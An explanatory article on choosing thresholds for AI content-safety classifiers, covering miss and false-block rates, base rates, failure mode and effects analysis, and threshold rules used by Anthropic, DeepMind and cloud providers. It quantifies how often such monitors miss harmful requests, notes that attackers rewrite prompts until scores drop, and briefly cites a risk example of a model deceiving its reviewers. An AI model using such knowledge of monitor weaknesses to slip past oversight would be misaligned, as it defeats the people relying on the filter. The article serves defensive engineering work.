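# Setting thresholds for AI content filters: missed harm, wrongly blocked requests and the risk analysis that depends on both

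## Content classifiers, thresholds and counting a filter as a safeguard

A content classifier is an automated system that scores how likely a request to an AI model, or the model's answer, is to be harmful. Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use classifiers to keep people from getting help with such things as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. The models are also trained to refuse these requests, but in the Google DeepMind paper *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) judged that current training techniques are not robust enough to serve as the only defence. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have each described how they screen live traffic, according to a summary in *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design.

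A content classifier gives each request a score, and the filter blocks requests that score above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold lets less harm through but blocks more harmless requests. Organisations that have to show that a system is acceptably safe may also count the filter as a safeguard in a formal risk analysis and rate some danger lower because of it. That rating then depends on the filter's error rate, which changes with the threshold.

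### What the classifier scores

The simplest filter scores only the request. Kramár and colleagues studied such filters for cyberattack requests sent to Google's Gemini models. A request filter can act before the model writes anything, but some requests look innocent until the answer appears.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Anthropic with separate classifiers for requests and answers. At every token (a word or piece of a word) the model writes, the answer classifier uses the text so far to score how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If any score exceeds the threshold, the system stops the answer there. It cannot reverse that decision, so whether an answer is blocked depends on its highest score, and a long answer has more chances to reach a high one.

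Anthropic later combined the screening of requests and answers in one classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an "exchange classifier" that scores the request first and then scores the answer in batches of tokens, taking the request into account. A passage that looks harmless by itself may be plainly harmful as a reply to a particular question. Because of the added context, the exchange classifier needed about 50% more computation than the older pair of classifiers.

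All of these systems depend on a written description of what counts as harmful. Sharma and colleagues call theirs a constitution. Their constitution for chemical weapons classes explanations of high-school chemistry as harmless and the purification of restricted chemicals as harmful. A language model turns such rules into training examples. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), a classifier that anyone can download, receives a short policy and a list of 27 categories with each exchange. The policy treats academic and defensive discussion as safe, and an answer that opens with a refusal but then complies as unsafe.

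Classifiers produce the score in different ways. Some are language models that write out a label, "safe" or "unsafe". *HaloGuard 2.0* replaces the written label with a small mathematical layer that estimates, at each token, the probability that the text is unsafe, because writing a label at every token would multiply the computation. Kramár and colleagues used activation probes, small models that add very little computation because their input is the internal numbers the guarded model has already computed.

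### From score to action

Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, set out the step from score to decision for a classifier that writes labels. Before it writes its first word, the model assigns a raw value *s* to "safe" and *u* to "unsafe". The unsafe probability is

p = exp(u) / (exp(s) + exp(u)),

and the system blocks the item if p is at or above the threshold τ. Their example settings for τ are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. A low threshold means a sensitive filter, so a record that describes a filter's setting only as "low" is ambiguous, and whoever writes it should give the number.

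Some classifiers don't have a continuously adjustable threshold. Wang and Li contrast their system with Qwen3Guard, which sorts items into safe, unsafe and controversial. Its strict mode blocks controversial items and its loose mode allows them, which effectively gives users a choice between two fixed thresholds.

A score can also trigger actions other than blocking. The design in *SAGE* (2026) uses probabilities for six kinds of harm, along with estimates of severity and uncertainty, to choose among five escalating actions: a normal answer, a restricted answer, a refusal, internal review and an incident process. Other systems send a flagged request to a second classifier or to a less capable model.

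A filter can fail to stop harmful text even when its classifier scores the text correctly. During Anthropic's tests of its early classifiers, one report seemed to show that the system had been completely defeated. Sharma and colleagues traced it to an implementation error that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

### Error rates and what they are shares of

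A filter can be wrong in two ways. The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of harmful items that the classifier lets through, and recall is one minus the miss rate. The false-block rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless items that the classifier blocks. The two rates at a given threshold make up the classifier's operating point.

Three more quantities depend on the mix of traffic. Prevalence is the share of all requests that are harmful. Precision is the share of blocked requests that are harmful. The traffic block rate is the share of all requests that the filter blocks. When harmful requests are rare, the traffic block rate nearly equals the false-block rate, so a company can estimate the false-block rate by counting its blocks, without knowing which of them were mistakes.

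Published results often mix these populations. Sharma and colleagues reported that their model with classifiers refused over 95% of a set of synthetic jailbreak attempts (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards), against 14% without them. The miss rate for that set was therefore below 5%. They also reported that refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points on live traffic, measured as a share of everything that real users sent.

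A classifier's false-block and miss rates also vary with the material it is tested on. Kramár and colleagues tracked four false-block rates on different harmless material and five miss rates on different kinds of attack. Some of the harmless material was hard negatives, which are harmless items that closely resemble harmful ones. These are common in cybersecurity, because defenders and attackers ask much the same questions about how an attack works.

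A miss rate is hard to interpret without the rules used to label the test prompts. Wang and Li tested the largest Qwen3Guard model on several collections of English prompts, using F1, which combines precision and recall (100 is perfect). On ToxicChat, the loose mode scored 82.8 and the strict mode 68.9. On Aegis, the order reversed, with 76.0 for loose and 91.4 for strict. Wang and Li attribute such reversals to inconsistent labelling, since the people who built the collections drew the line between harmful and harmless in different places.

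### One classifier at four thresholds

An invented example shows how the threshold ties the two rates together. Suppose that the scores of harmless requests follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean 0, and that the scores of harmful requests follow one with mean 3. Both have a standard deviation of 1. The curves overlap, so no threshold separates them cleanly. For a threshold *t*, the false-block rate is the part of the harmless curve to the right of *t*, and the miss rate is the part of the harmful curve to its left:

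false-block rate = 1 − Φ(t)

miss rate = Φ(t − 3)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

Now add volume. The service receives 10 million requests a day, and 1 in 10,000 is harmful, which makes 1,000 harmful requests a day.

| Threshold | False-block rate | Miss rate | Harmless requests blocked per day | Harmful requests stopped per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
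| 2.33 | 1% | 25% | about 100,000 | 750 | 0.7% |
| 2.58 | 0.5% | 34% | about 50,000 | 664 | 1.3% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 54% | about 10,000 | 464 | 4.4% |
| 3.29 | 0.05% | 61% | about 5,000 | 386 | 7.2% |

All four miss rates describe the same classifier. One engineer can correctly report that it misses 25% and another that it misses 61%, even if the model, its training and its traffic are the same in both cases.

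The false-block rates in the table are realistic. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold of their exchange classifier so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations, and their final system flagged 0.05% of live traffic. The table's miss rates do not apply to those systems, because the distance between the two curves is made up.

Engineers plot the operating points as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, with the false-block rate on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical axis. Each threshold gives one point on the curve, so changing the threshold only moves the operating point along it, and raising the curve requires a better classifier. For example, if harmful scores centred on 4 instead of 3, the miss rate at a 0.1% false-block rate would fall from 54% to 18%.

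A common summary of the curve is the area under it, which equals the chance that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one. In the example, the area is 0.98 out of a possible 1. But it covers every false-block rate from 0 to 100%, and a service with millions of ordinary users can tolerate only very low rates. At those rates, the same classifier misses between a quarter and well over half of the harmful requests.

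Precision is low because of the base rate, with harmless requests outnumbering harmful ones by 9,999 to 1. At a 1% false-block rate, the filter blocks about 133 harmless requests for every harmful one it stops, and at a 0.1% rate it blocks about 22. The threshold with the 0.1% rate has a precision of 4.4% on the service's own traffic, but would have a precision of 99.8% on a test set where half the items are harmful. The miss rate and the false-block rate would be the same in both places, provided the kinds of harmful and harmless items were the same.

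As the threshold falls, the filter blocks more harmless requests for each additional harmful one it stops. Going from a 0.05% to a 0.1% false-block rate stops 78 more harmful requests a day and blocks about 5,000 more harmless ones, or 64 for each additional harmful request stopped. Going from 0.5% to 1% stops only 85 more harmful requests a day and blocks another 50,000 harmless ones, or nearly 600 for each.

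In the example, blocking only requests that are more likely than not to be harmful puts the threshold at 4.57, where the filter misses 94% of harmful requests. A threshold of 1.5, halfway between the two curves, is where a classifier trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless items would give a request a probability of 0.5. It does no better in practice. The miss rate is under 7%, but so is the false-block rate, which in this traffic means blocking nearly 670,000 harmless requests a day. Any filter that stops a useful share of rare harm will mostly block people who meant no harm, and how many of them to block is a matter of policy as well as statistics.

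Real score distributions are messier than two bell curves. Hard negatives, which are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, give the harmless curve a longer tail on the right. This raises the false-block rate at any threshold low enough to catch many harmful requests. Attackers also rewrite their requests until the scores drop, so the harmful curve can move left while the filter is in use.

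### Failure mode and effects analysis

Engineers in other fields have long had to write down how much they rely on a safeguard, and a standard tool for this is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). *MIL-STD-1629A*, a US military standard from 1980, set out an early procedure. A team lists the ways a system can fail and records the cause of each failure, its effect and whatever exists to prevent or limit it.

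In the common civilian version, the team also rates each failure from 1 to 10 on three scales, where higher is worse. Severity is how bad the worst effect would be, occurrence is how likely the cause is, and detection is how likely the fault is to escape notice. A detection rating of 1 therefore means the fault will almost certainly be found. The three ratings are multiplied to give the risk priority number. Accendo Reliability's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* (2018), a presentation based on a textbook by the consultant Carl Carlson, uses the example of a bicycle brake that fails to slow the wheel because its cable breaks. The ratings are 10 for severity, 6 for occurrence and 4 for detection, which gives a risk priority number of 240.

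Carlson's presentation describes the risk priority number as subjective and not continuous, and tells teams to attend to high severity whatever the number is. Partly because of these faults, later practice introduced "action priority", which gives most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection, as Relyence's *FMEA Monitoring and System Response (FMEA-MSR)* explains.

Crediting a control means lowering one of these ratings because the control exists. In an example from the US Army manual *TM 5-698-4*, a compressor in a cooling system overheats for lack of lubrication and seizes, the room warms up and the computers in it malfunction. That deserves a severity of 7 or 8, but the team may assign a 2 or 3 if the system can detect the problem, shut the compressor down and start a spare. The lower rating depends on the sensor, the shutdown and the spare all working as the team assumed.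 If any of them stops doing so, the rating becomes wrong even though the worksheet hasn't changed.

*MIL-STD-1629A* also describes how some disasters need a double failure, in which the main system exceeds its limit and the safety device meant to catch it fails too. Harm gets through a filtered AI model in the same way, when someone sends a harmful request that the model would answer and the classifier misses it. The classifier's failure usually goes unnoticed, because a missed request looks in the logs like any other request that the filter allowed.

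FMEA is still unusual in AI. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, counted FMECA, a variant that also ranks failures by how critical they are, among methods that are uncommon or entirely new in the field. AI researchers who have tried FMEA tend to give ratings in words. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) uses the example of a model that learns to deceive its human reviewers, and rates severity as catastrophic, occurrence as low but not zero, and the chance of detection as extremely low. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, omit the ratings and list detection signals and engineering controls beside each failure.

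### Where a running filter belongs

A team that wants to credit a content filter has to choose which rating to lower, and the engineering literature disagrees about which one. Classic design FMEA uses "detection" more narrowly than the ordinary sense in which a classifier detects things. Carlson's presentation defines detection controls as those that find a fault before the design goes into production, such as a durability test on the brake. By that definition, a filter running in service is not a detection control, although a pre-launch red-team exercise, in which testers deliberately attack the system, is one.

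Practice is looser than the definition. In the same presentation, "controls" in general can include actions that detect a problem in service before it becomes catastrophic. A University of Idaho handout has separate detection columns for products in service and for quality control in manufacturing. Accendo Reliability's *Example of In-service Detection Scale* (2018) gives automatic continuous monitoring the three best ratings, 1 to 3. This last scale suits content filters badly because it grades the type of monitor more than how well the monitor works. A rating of 3 requires only that the monitoring "possibly" detects the fault, so a classifier that misses 54% of harmful requests could receive it.

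The Army manual treats detection as part of severity because its facilities differ from a car factory. A carmaker wants above all to keep defective parts from leaving the plant, so finding a defect in time matters about as much as how serious it is. The operators of a facility that has to keep running care about what happens after a fault. A filter does intervene after a fault, as the compressor's shutdown does, but lowering the severity rating is still a poor way to credit it, because weapon instructions that get past a classifier are as dangerous as they would have been without one.

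Counting the filter towards occurrence is easier to defend, depending on how the team words the failure. If the failure is "a harmful answer reaches the user", the filter prevents some of those events, and Carlson's presentation counts preventive controls towards occurrence. If the failure is "the model writes a harmful answer", the filter can only catch the answer after it has been written.

The car industry eventually created a separate form for this situation. The 2019 handbook from its American and German trade bodies added a supplement for monitoring and system response, which Quality Training Portal's *AIAG-VDA FMEA-MSRs* describes. The supplement is for products that monitor themselves for faults during customer use, and it replaces the occurrence and detection ratings with ratings for frequency and monitoring. SAE International's *Potential Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)*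 (2021), a revision of the J1739 standard, also adopted it. This form fits a content filter best because it covers both whether the monitor detects the fault and whether the response keeps the system safe. Anthropic's 128 stray tokens resulted from a failure in the response, which a detection rating alone would not have covered.

A team should credit the filter in only one column. Suppose a filter would justify halving either the occurrence or the detection rating in the bicycle example. Either change alone lowers the risk priority number from 240 to 120. A team that makes both changes counts the filter twice and gets 60.

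The ratings are also too coarse to replace the miss rate. On the Army manual's occurrence scale, a failure rate of 1 in 10 or worse is rated 10, and a rate of 1 in 10,000 is rated 1. All four miss rates in the worked example are rated 10 when counted per harmful request and 1 when counted per request of any kind. Either way, the rating is the same at the lowest threshold, where 250 harmful requests get through each day, as at the highest, where 614 do.

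## How deployers choose a threshold

The miss rate in a team's risk analysis depends on the threshold someone chose. Some deployers weigh how bad it is to miss harm against how bad it is to block a legitimate request. Others cap the false-block rate and catch as much harm as they can under the cap, use a formula that doesn't require estimating how bad each error is, or keep the default setting. For the invented classifier in the previous section, these methods give thresholds from about 0.5 to 4.6 and miss rates from under 1% to 94%.

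### Weighing the two errors

The textbook method is to block a request whenever letting it through would cost more, on average, than blocking it. Let p be the probability that a request with a given score is harmful, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false block. Letting the request through costs p × M on average, and blocking it costs (1 − p) × F. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

p > F / (F + M).

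A classifier's score is rarely equal to this p, because p depends on how common harm is in the service's own traffic. Bayes' rule makes the connection. The odds that a request is harmful are the odds before anyone looks at the score, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common that score is among harmful requests than among harmless ones. The rule then becomes to block when

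likelihood ratio > (F / M) × (1 − prevalence) / prevalence.

In the example, the likelihood ratio at score *s* is exp(3*s* − 4.5), and a prevalence of 1 in 10,000 makes the last term 9,999. If a miss were only as bad as a false block, the filter would block only at likelihood ratios above 9,999, which correspond to scores above 4.57. That threshold misses 94% of the harm. For something as serious as weapon instructions, a miss is far worse than a false block, so the threshold should be lower.

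A team can also use the rule in reverse to find how many false blocks are as bad as one miss, given its current threshold. At a 0.1% false-block rate, the threshold is 3.09 and the likelihood ratio there is 118. Dividing 9,999 by 118 gives 85, so a team that is content with this threshold considers one miss as bad as about 85 false blocks. The figure is about 46 at a 0.05% false-block rate and about 840 at 1%. These numbers are useful in meetings because people who have never seen a score distribution can still say whether they would turn away 85 harmless users, or 840, to stop one harmful request.

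The threshold depends as much on the prevalence of harmful requests as on the weight given to a miss, and a tenfold error in either estimate shifts the threshold by the same amount. Suppose the team still counts one missed harmful request as heavily as 85 wrongly blocked requests, but harmful requests fall from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. The threshold should then rise to 3.86, which raises the miss rate from 54% to 80%. Prevalence is also hard to measure, because a count of blocked requests leaves out the harmful ones the filter missed.

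The harm from a missed request is even harder to estimate. Most missed requests probably cause no harm, but a very few could lead to a disaster, so the average depends on rare events for which there is little data. The harm also varies by subject, so a filter for insults and a filter for nerve agents should have different thresholds even if their score curves are identical.

### The weights behind the Gemini probes

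Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold for each of their cyberattack probes by minimising a weighted average of error rates on validation data, which they kept apart from both training and the final test. The published weights were 50 for false blocks of ordinary requests, 5 for misses and 2 for false blocks of hard negatives. They reasoned that the filter should almost never block ordinary requests, but that occasionally blocking a harmless security question is acceptable. They also trained each type of probe 100 times from different random starting points and kept the run with the lowest weighted error, so the weights also affected which probe they kept.

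In the example service, these weights value one miss at about 1,000 false blocks, even though the false-block rate has ten times the weight of the miss rate. The weights multiply rates, and the two rates are shares of very different numbers of requests. One percentage point of the false-block rate is 100,000 requests a day, and one percentage point of the miss rate is 10. A weight of 50 spread over 100,000 false blocks is 0.0005 each, while a weight of 5 spread over 10 misses is 0.5 each.

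With these weights, the number of ordinary false blocks that count as much as one miss depends on prevalence. It is about 100 when 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and about 10,000 when 1 in 100,000 is. The threshold doesn't change, because weights of 50 and 5 always mean blocking at likelihood ratios above 10. A team that borrows these weights should work out what they imply for its own traffic before defending them as a judgement about how bad each kind of error is.

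The weight of 2 on hard negatives had no effect on the threshold, because the validation data contained only ordinary short requests and short attacks. Hard negatives appeared in the training and test data, so their weight counted only in the final test score. The team found out how often the probe would block a security professional with a legitimate question after it had set the threshold.

In an earlier version of the work, misses had a weight of 1. Kramár and colleagues raised it to 5 because the miss rates were extremely high, and they published both sets of results. These are the error rates of the probe design they selected for further experiments:

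| Test material | Misses weighted 5 | Misses weighted 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless requests blocked** | | |
| Ordinary short requests | 0.7% | 0.21% |
| Ordinary requests with very long attached text | 1.23% | 0.37% |
| Hard negatives, short | 6.71% | 2.01% |
| Hard negatives, several turns | 11.48% | 1.64% |
| **Harmful requests missed** | | |
| Short attacks | 8.58% | 16.71% |
| Attacks with very long attached text | 3.03% | 9.96% |
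| Attacks over several turns | 26.25% | 39.38% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.41% | 7.67% |
| Attacks rewritten by a language model | 42.46% | 69.61% |

Changing the weights roughly halved the misses on short attacks and more than tripled the false blocks of ordinary requests. The team had looked at the error rates that one set of weights produced, disliked them and tried another set. That is a sensible way to work, but it means the weights reflect the error rates the team found acceptable, not an estimate of the damage a successful cyberattack would do.

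The weighted test error was 0.88% with the old weight and 2.64% with the new one, even though every miss rate was higher with the old weight. A lower weight on misses makes each miss add less to the weighted error, so these errors are comparable only when the weights are the same.

The ordinary requests that Kramár and colleagues used to set the threshold had nothing to do with coding, while those in the test were all about coding. They deliberately chose different material to avoid tuning the threshold on the kind of requests they tested it on. The 0.7% is therefore a fair indication of how a threshold performs on unfamiliar traffic. It describes the probe alone, before the team paired it with a language model that examined the uncertain cases.

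### A fixed budget for false blocks

Kramár and colleagues also experimented with hard limits on the false-block rate, but found the results confusing because the score jumped whenever a probe crossed a limit. Other teams have made a limit the main rule. They decide what share of harmless requests they can afford to block and then choose the threshold that catches the most harm within it:

maximise recall, subject to false-block rate ≤ α,

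where α is the budget. This is the Neyman–Pearson approach, after the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who proved that the best test under such a limit is again to block at high likelihood ratios. For a single classifier the procedure is simple. The team scores a large sample of harmless requests, sorts them and puts the threshold at the point where the top α of them would be blocked. With 10,000 harmless requests and a budget of 0.1%, the threshold is the tenth-highest score.

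The procedure doesn't require estimates of prevalence or of how bad each error is, and it uses harmless requests, which are easy to collect, instead of harmful examples. This makes a budget attractive when a miss could be catastrophic and nobody can credibly estimate how much harm it would do. The budget still implies a weight for a miss relative to a false block, even if nobody calculates it. In the example, a budget of 0.1% gives the threshold of 3.09, which implies the same 85 false blocks per miss as before.

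The two rules respond differently to changes in traffic and in the classifier. If harmful requests become ten times more common, the cost rule lowers the threshold, while a false-block budget leaves it unchanged. For the improved example classifier, whose harmful scores centre on 4, a 0.1% budget uses the whole improvement to lower the miss rate, to 18%. With the cost ratio held at 85, the cost rule would use part of the improvement to block fewer harmless requests, giving a false-block rate of 0.07% and a miss rate of 21%.

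Anthropic used budgets for the classifiers that Sharma and colleagues described in January 2025, after a prototype that refused about 44% of the traffic on its Claude.ai service. There were two thresholds to set, one for requests and one for answers. A harmless conversation can fall foul of either, so both draw on the same budget, and many pairs of thresholds use it up. The team tried combinations of the two and kept the pair that caught the most attempts in its collection of jailbreaks, subject to three limits on the whole system:

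- on WildChat conversations of several turns, the false-block rate could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points over the model without classifiers;
- on single WildChat requests, it could be at most 5%;
- on OR-Bench, a benchmark of over-refusal, it could rise by at most 5 percentage points.

The looser limit on OR-Bench resembles the low weight that Kramár and colleagues gave to hard negatives, because both teams accepted more false blocks on harmless requests that look harmful than on everyday conversation. Two of the limits apply only to refusals that the classifiers add, while the 5% limit on single requests applies to the system's overall false-block rate, including refusals by the model itself.

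Refusals on live traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points as a result, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. When the team applied the improved method to the prototype's broader set of rules, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the false-block rate on live traffic was about 1.74%. Meeting a budget on public test data doesn't guarantee any particular rate in service, so the team has to measure the live rate separately.

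The measured false-block rate also depends on chance, especially in small samples. In the example with 10,000 harmless requests, the true rate at the tenth-highest score could easily be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.17%. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) screened prompts for a small language model using Jev, a model that returns a probability in answer to a question set by the developer. They tuned the threshold so that the system refused at most 10% of the harmless prompts in one part of their data, but it refused 14% in the part they had held back. The held-back part had only 100 harmless prompts, so chance could explain the four extra refusals. A team that has promised its users a limit should choose a threshold with a measured false-block rate slightly below it.

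Their figures also show that with a larger budget for wrongly blocked harmless prompts, the system answered fewer harmful ones. With a budget of 4%, the best threshold was 0.765 and the system answered 4.6% of the 720 harmful prompts. With a budget of 10%, the best threshold was 0.51 and it answered 2.4%. These budgets are far larger than Anthropic's 0.5%, partly because the harmless prompts came from XSTest, a test set in which safe questions resemble unsafe ones and so are harder to classify. The record should therefore give both the percentage and the collection of harmless requests it applies to.

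### Youden's index and the zero-miss threshold

Deployers can also choose a threshold without weighing costs or setting a budget. One way is to maximise Youden's index, a measure from medical testing that equals recall minus the false-block rate. This also minimises the sum of the miss rate and the false-block rate. Many researchers use the index because it requires no judgement calls and gives the point on the ROC curve farthest above the diagonal.

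But using the index implies a judgment about how bad a miss is compared with a false block. The index gives the two rates equal weight, which amounts to blocking at any likelihood ratio above 1. In the example, that puts the threshold at 1.5, halfway between the two curves. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, it treats one miss as being as bad as 9,999 false blocks. That might be defensible for a filter against mass-casualty weapons, but a team should choose it deliberately. The index is much better suited to a clinic where a large share of patients have the disease than to a chatbot where almost every user is harmless.

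To set a zero-miss threshold, a team collects known harmful examples and uses the lowest score among them as the threshold, so that the filter catches every example in the collection. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, compared this rule with Youden's index on three classifiers they had trained to spot toxic text. They tested on 100 harmful and 100 harmless items.

For the classifier built on BERT, an older and fairly small language model, Youden's index gave a threshold of 0.48, at which the classifier missed 14 harmful items and blocked 6 harmless ones. At its zero-miss threshold of 0.13, it blocked 59 harmless items. The classifier built on GPT-2 missed 15 harmful items and blocked 25 harmless ones at its Youden threshold of 0.37, and blocked 83 harmless ones at its zero-miss threshold of 0.15. Only the largest classifier, built on Llama-3.1-8B, separated harmful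 from harmless items well enough for both rules to give the same threshold, 0.80, at which it missed nothing and blocked 3 harmless items.

The thresholds that caught all 100 harmful items in the smaller set did not catch everything in a larger one. When Kezins and colleagues ran the classifiers on 10,000 harmful items, the lowest scores were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, each below that classifier's threshold. Catching 100 out of 100 items is consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

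Kezins and colleagues estimated the remaining gap by fitting bell-shaped distributions to the classifiers' internal representations of the 10,000 items and calculating how much of each distribution lay above the threshold. For Llama the estimate was 80%, although the classifier had caught every harmful item in the test. This estimate is rough, because for the largest model they had to ignore correlations between the internal numbers, but it is a reason not to treat a perfect score on 100 items as a guarantee.

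The rule also blocks more harmless requests as the test set grows. In the example, the lowest score among 100 harmful requests is typically about 0.5, and a threshold there blocks 31% of harmless requests. With 10,000 harmful requests, the lowest score is typically about −0.85, and the threshold blocks 80%. Each additional harmful example can lower the threshold but never raise it, so a team that tests thoroughly ends up with an unusable filter.

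Under the zero-miss rule, a single doubtful label could set the threshold for everybody. The low-scoring items that Kezins and colleagues print include an exchange in which the user lists sexist remarks and the model replies with an unrelated sentence about local news. Whether that exchange is harmful depends on whether the label is for the prompt or the reply. A team could reduce the problem by ignoring the lowest-scoring 1% of harmful examples, but it would then be choosing a miss rate of 1% and should say so.

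Applied to the example classifier at a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Threshold | False-block rate | Miss rate | False blocks that one miss is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both errors cost the same | 4.57 | 0.0002% | 94% | 1 |
| Budget of 0.1% | 3.09 | 0.1% | 54% | 85 |
| Weights of 50 and 5 on the two rates | 2.27 | 1.2% | 23% | 1,000 |
| Youden's index | 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 9,999 |
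| Zero misses among 100 harmful examples | about 0.5 | 31% | 0.6% | about 200,000 |

### The default of 0.5 and the best F1

Many deployers never choose a threshold and keep the classifier's default, which is usually 0.5 for classifiers that output a probability. A threshold of 0.5 would be right if the score were the true probability of harm in the service's own traffic and a miss were exactly as bad as a false block, but neither condition is likely to hold.

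Whether a threshold such as 0.5 is too high or too low, and by how much, depends on how the developers trained the classifier. If the score is the true probability of harm, the team that considers one miss as bad as 85 false blocks should block at about 0.012, so 0.5 is far too high. If the developers trained the classifier on equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, its scores overstate the probability of harm in ordinary traffic. The same team should then block at about 0.992, so 0.5 is far too low.

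A threshold of 0.5 can be too high for some filters and too low for others. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested classifiers on prompts and answers in English and seven Southeast Asian languages, and calculated F1 for three of the models at different thresholds. For two models built as safety filters, ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B, F1 was highest at a threshold of around 0.1 and fell as the threshold rose. At 0.5, both would let through a good deal of harmful content that they had scored as suspicious. In Cognetti and Krishnamachari's experiment with Jev, 0.5 was too low. The system refused 10.8% of the harmless XSTest prompts at that threshold. Raising it to 0.765 cut refusals to 4.0% but increased the share of harmful prompts answered from 2.4% to 4.6%.

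ShieldGemma should not necessarily run at 0.1 in service, because F1 depends on the mix of harmful and harmless items, and harmful items make up a far larger share of test sets than of real traffic. In the example, the threshold with the best F1 is about 1.45 on a test set where half the items are harmful, and the filter blocks about 7% of harmless requests. For the same classifier on traffic where 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, the threshold with the best F1 is about 3.9, and the filter misses about 81% of harmful requests. F1 is therefore a poor way to choose a threshold, though it is a reasonable way to show that a default is badly placed.

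Changing the threshold has little effect on some classifiers. The third model whose threshold Tasawong and colleagues varied was Gemma-3 27B, a general language model they had instructed to act as a filter. Its results hardly changed, and it tended to flag too much. Overconfidence may be part of the reason. The benchmark includes "sensitive" items on which human judges disagreed, and all three models tended to score these as clearly safe or clearly harmful. If nearly every score is close to 0 or 1, moving the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 changes few decisions.

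When a language model answers only "harmful" or "harmless", the nearest substitute for moving a threshold is to rewrite the model's instructions. Kramár and colleagues tried nine versions of the prompt for their Gemini classifiers and found that changing the prompt traded one kind of error for the other, much as moving a threshold does. None of the versions beat the original prompt on both error rates. However, a deployer cannot predict how much a change of wording will shift the two rates.

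The best threshold for a classifier may not be the best for the system that uses it. In Cognetti and Krishnamachari's study, Jev classified prompts most accurately at a threshold of 0.60, where its F1 was 0.971. The complete system, in which Jev screened prompts for the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, did best at 0.74, with a score of 0.948. One likely reason is that the language model refused 193 of the 720 harmful prompts even without a filter, so some of the prompts that Jev missed did no harm and the filter could be less strict.

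The comparison has weaknesses. The first score is F1 for harmful prompts only, while the second averages the F1 for harmful and harmless prompts, which by itself could favour a higher threshold. Cognetti and Krishnamachari also picked both thresholds on the same 970 prompts that they used to score them. And the model's answers to harmful prompts were not always harmful. One of the two researchers read 40 such answers from the unfiltered model and found that 6 were safe. The practical advice to tune the threshold with the model in place and count what reaches the user still holds.

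The choice of harmful test prompts matters as much as the choice of measure. The 720 harmful prompts came from two collections. On AdvBench, a set of blunt requests, Jev's average score was 0.98, and almost any threshold blocked nearly all of them. On the unsafe half of XSTest, the average was 0.87, and the share of prompts answered nearly doubled, from 7.5% at a threshold of 0.5 to 14.5% at 0.765. A team that tuned on AdvBench alone would conclude that the threshold hardly matters and that raising it is safe.

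### Settings in commercial filters

Businesses that rent a model from a large cloud company usually get a short list of named levels instead of a number. The names are not consistent between companies, as a comparison with the numerical presets of OpenGuardrails, the system that Wang and Li built, makes plain:

| Filter | Blocks least | Middle | Blocks most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini API | Block few | Block some | Block most |
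| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Low | Medium | High |
| Microsoft Foundry | High | Medium | Low |
| OpenGuardrails | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

"High" is the strictest content filter setting at Amazon and the most lenient at Microsoft. Amazon's levels set the strength of the filter, according to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. A low-strength filter blocks only content that the classifier rates as harmful with high confidence, while a high-strength filter also blocks content rated as harmful with medium or low confidence. Microsoft's levels set the minimum severity at which content can be blocked, so "low" flags content of low severity or higher, and "high" flags only the most severe content.

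Microsoft's overview of the Foundry guardrails mistakenly labels the low setting "least restrictive" and the high setting "most restrictive", although the descriptions beside them show the opposite. Microsoft repeats the labels in its guide to severity levels. The overview also lists a setting that is too restrictive, "High blocking", as a possible cause when the filter blocks legitimate content. An administrator who followed that hint and moved from high to low would block more legitimate content than before.

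The companies also measure different things. Google's *Safety settings*, its guide for Gemini API developers, explains that the filter assesses content by the probability that it is unsafe, not by how severe it would be. It gives the example of two sentences, "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The first might get a higher probability of being unsafe, even though many people would consider the second more severe.

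Google's cloud platform applies a different rule to the same models. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes separate scores for probability and severity. A filter configured in code will by default block content when either score reaches the chosen level, while one configured in the web console uses only the probability score. Two teams in one company could therefore both choose to block only "high" content and end up with different operating points.

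Under the cost rule, a deployer should multiply probability by severity, since a more severe harm justifies blocking at a lower probability. Google Cloud's either-or method is a crude version of that. It catches severe content that is only slightly likely to be harmful, which a filter based on probability alone would let through. But it also blocks content rated as severe when the probability of harm is negligible, and lets through content that is one step below the blocking level on both scores.

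Defaults also differ. For Gemini 2.5 and later models, the adjustable filters are off unless the customer turns them on. Google says this is because of the safety of the models themselves. It keeps some protections, such as those for child safety, that customers cannot adjust. However, one of Google Cloud's code examples still labels blocking at medium and above as the default. Microsoft filters text models at medium severity by default and image models at low, the stricter setting. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, the text default covers hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm in both prompts and answers. Customers need Microsoft's approval to turn the filters off.

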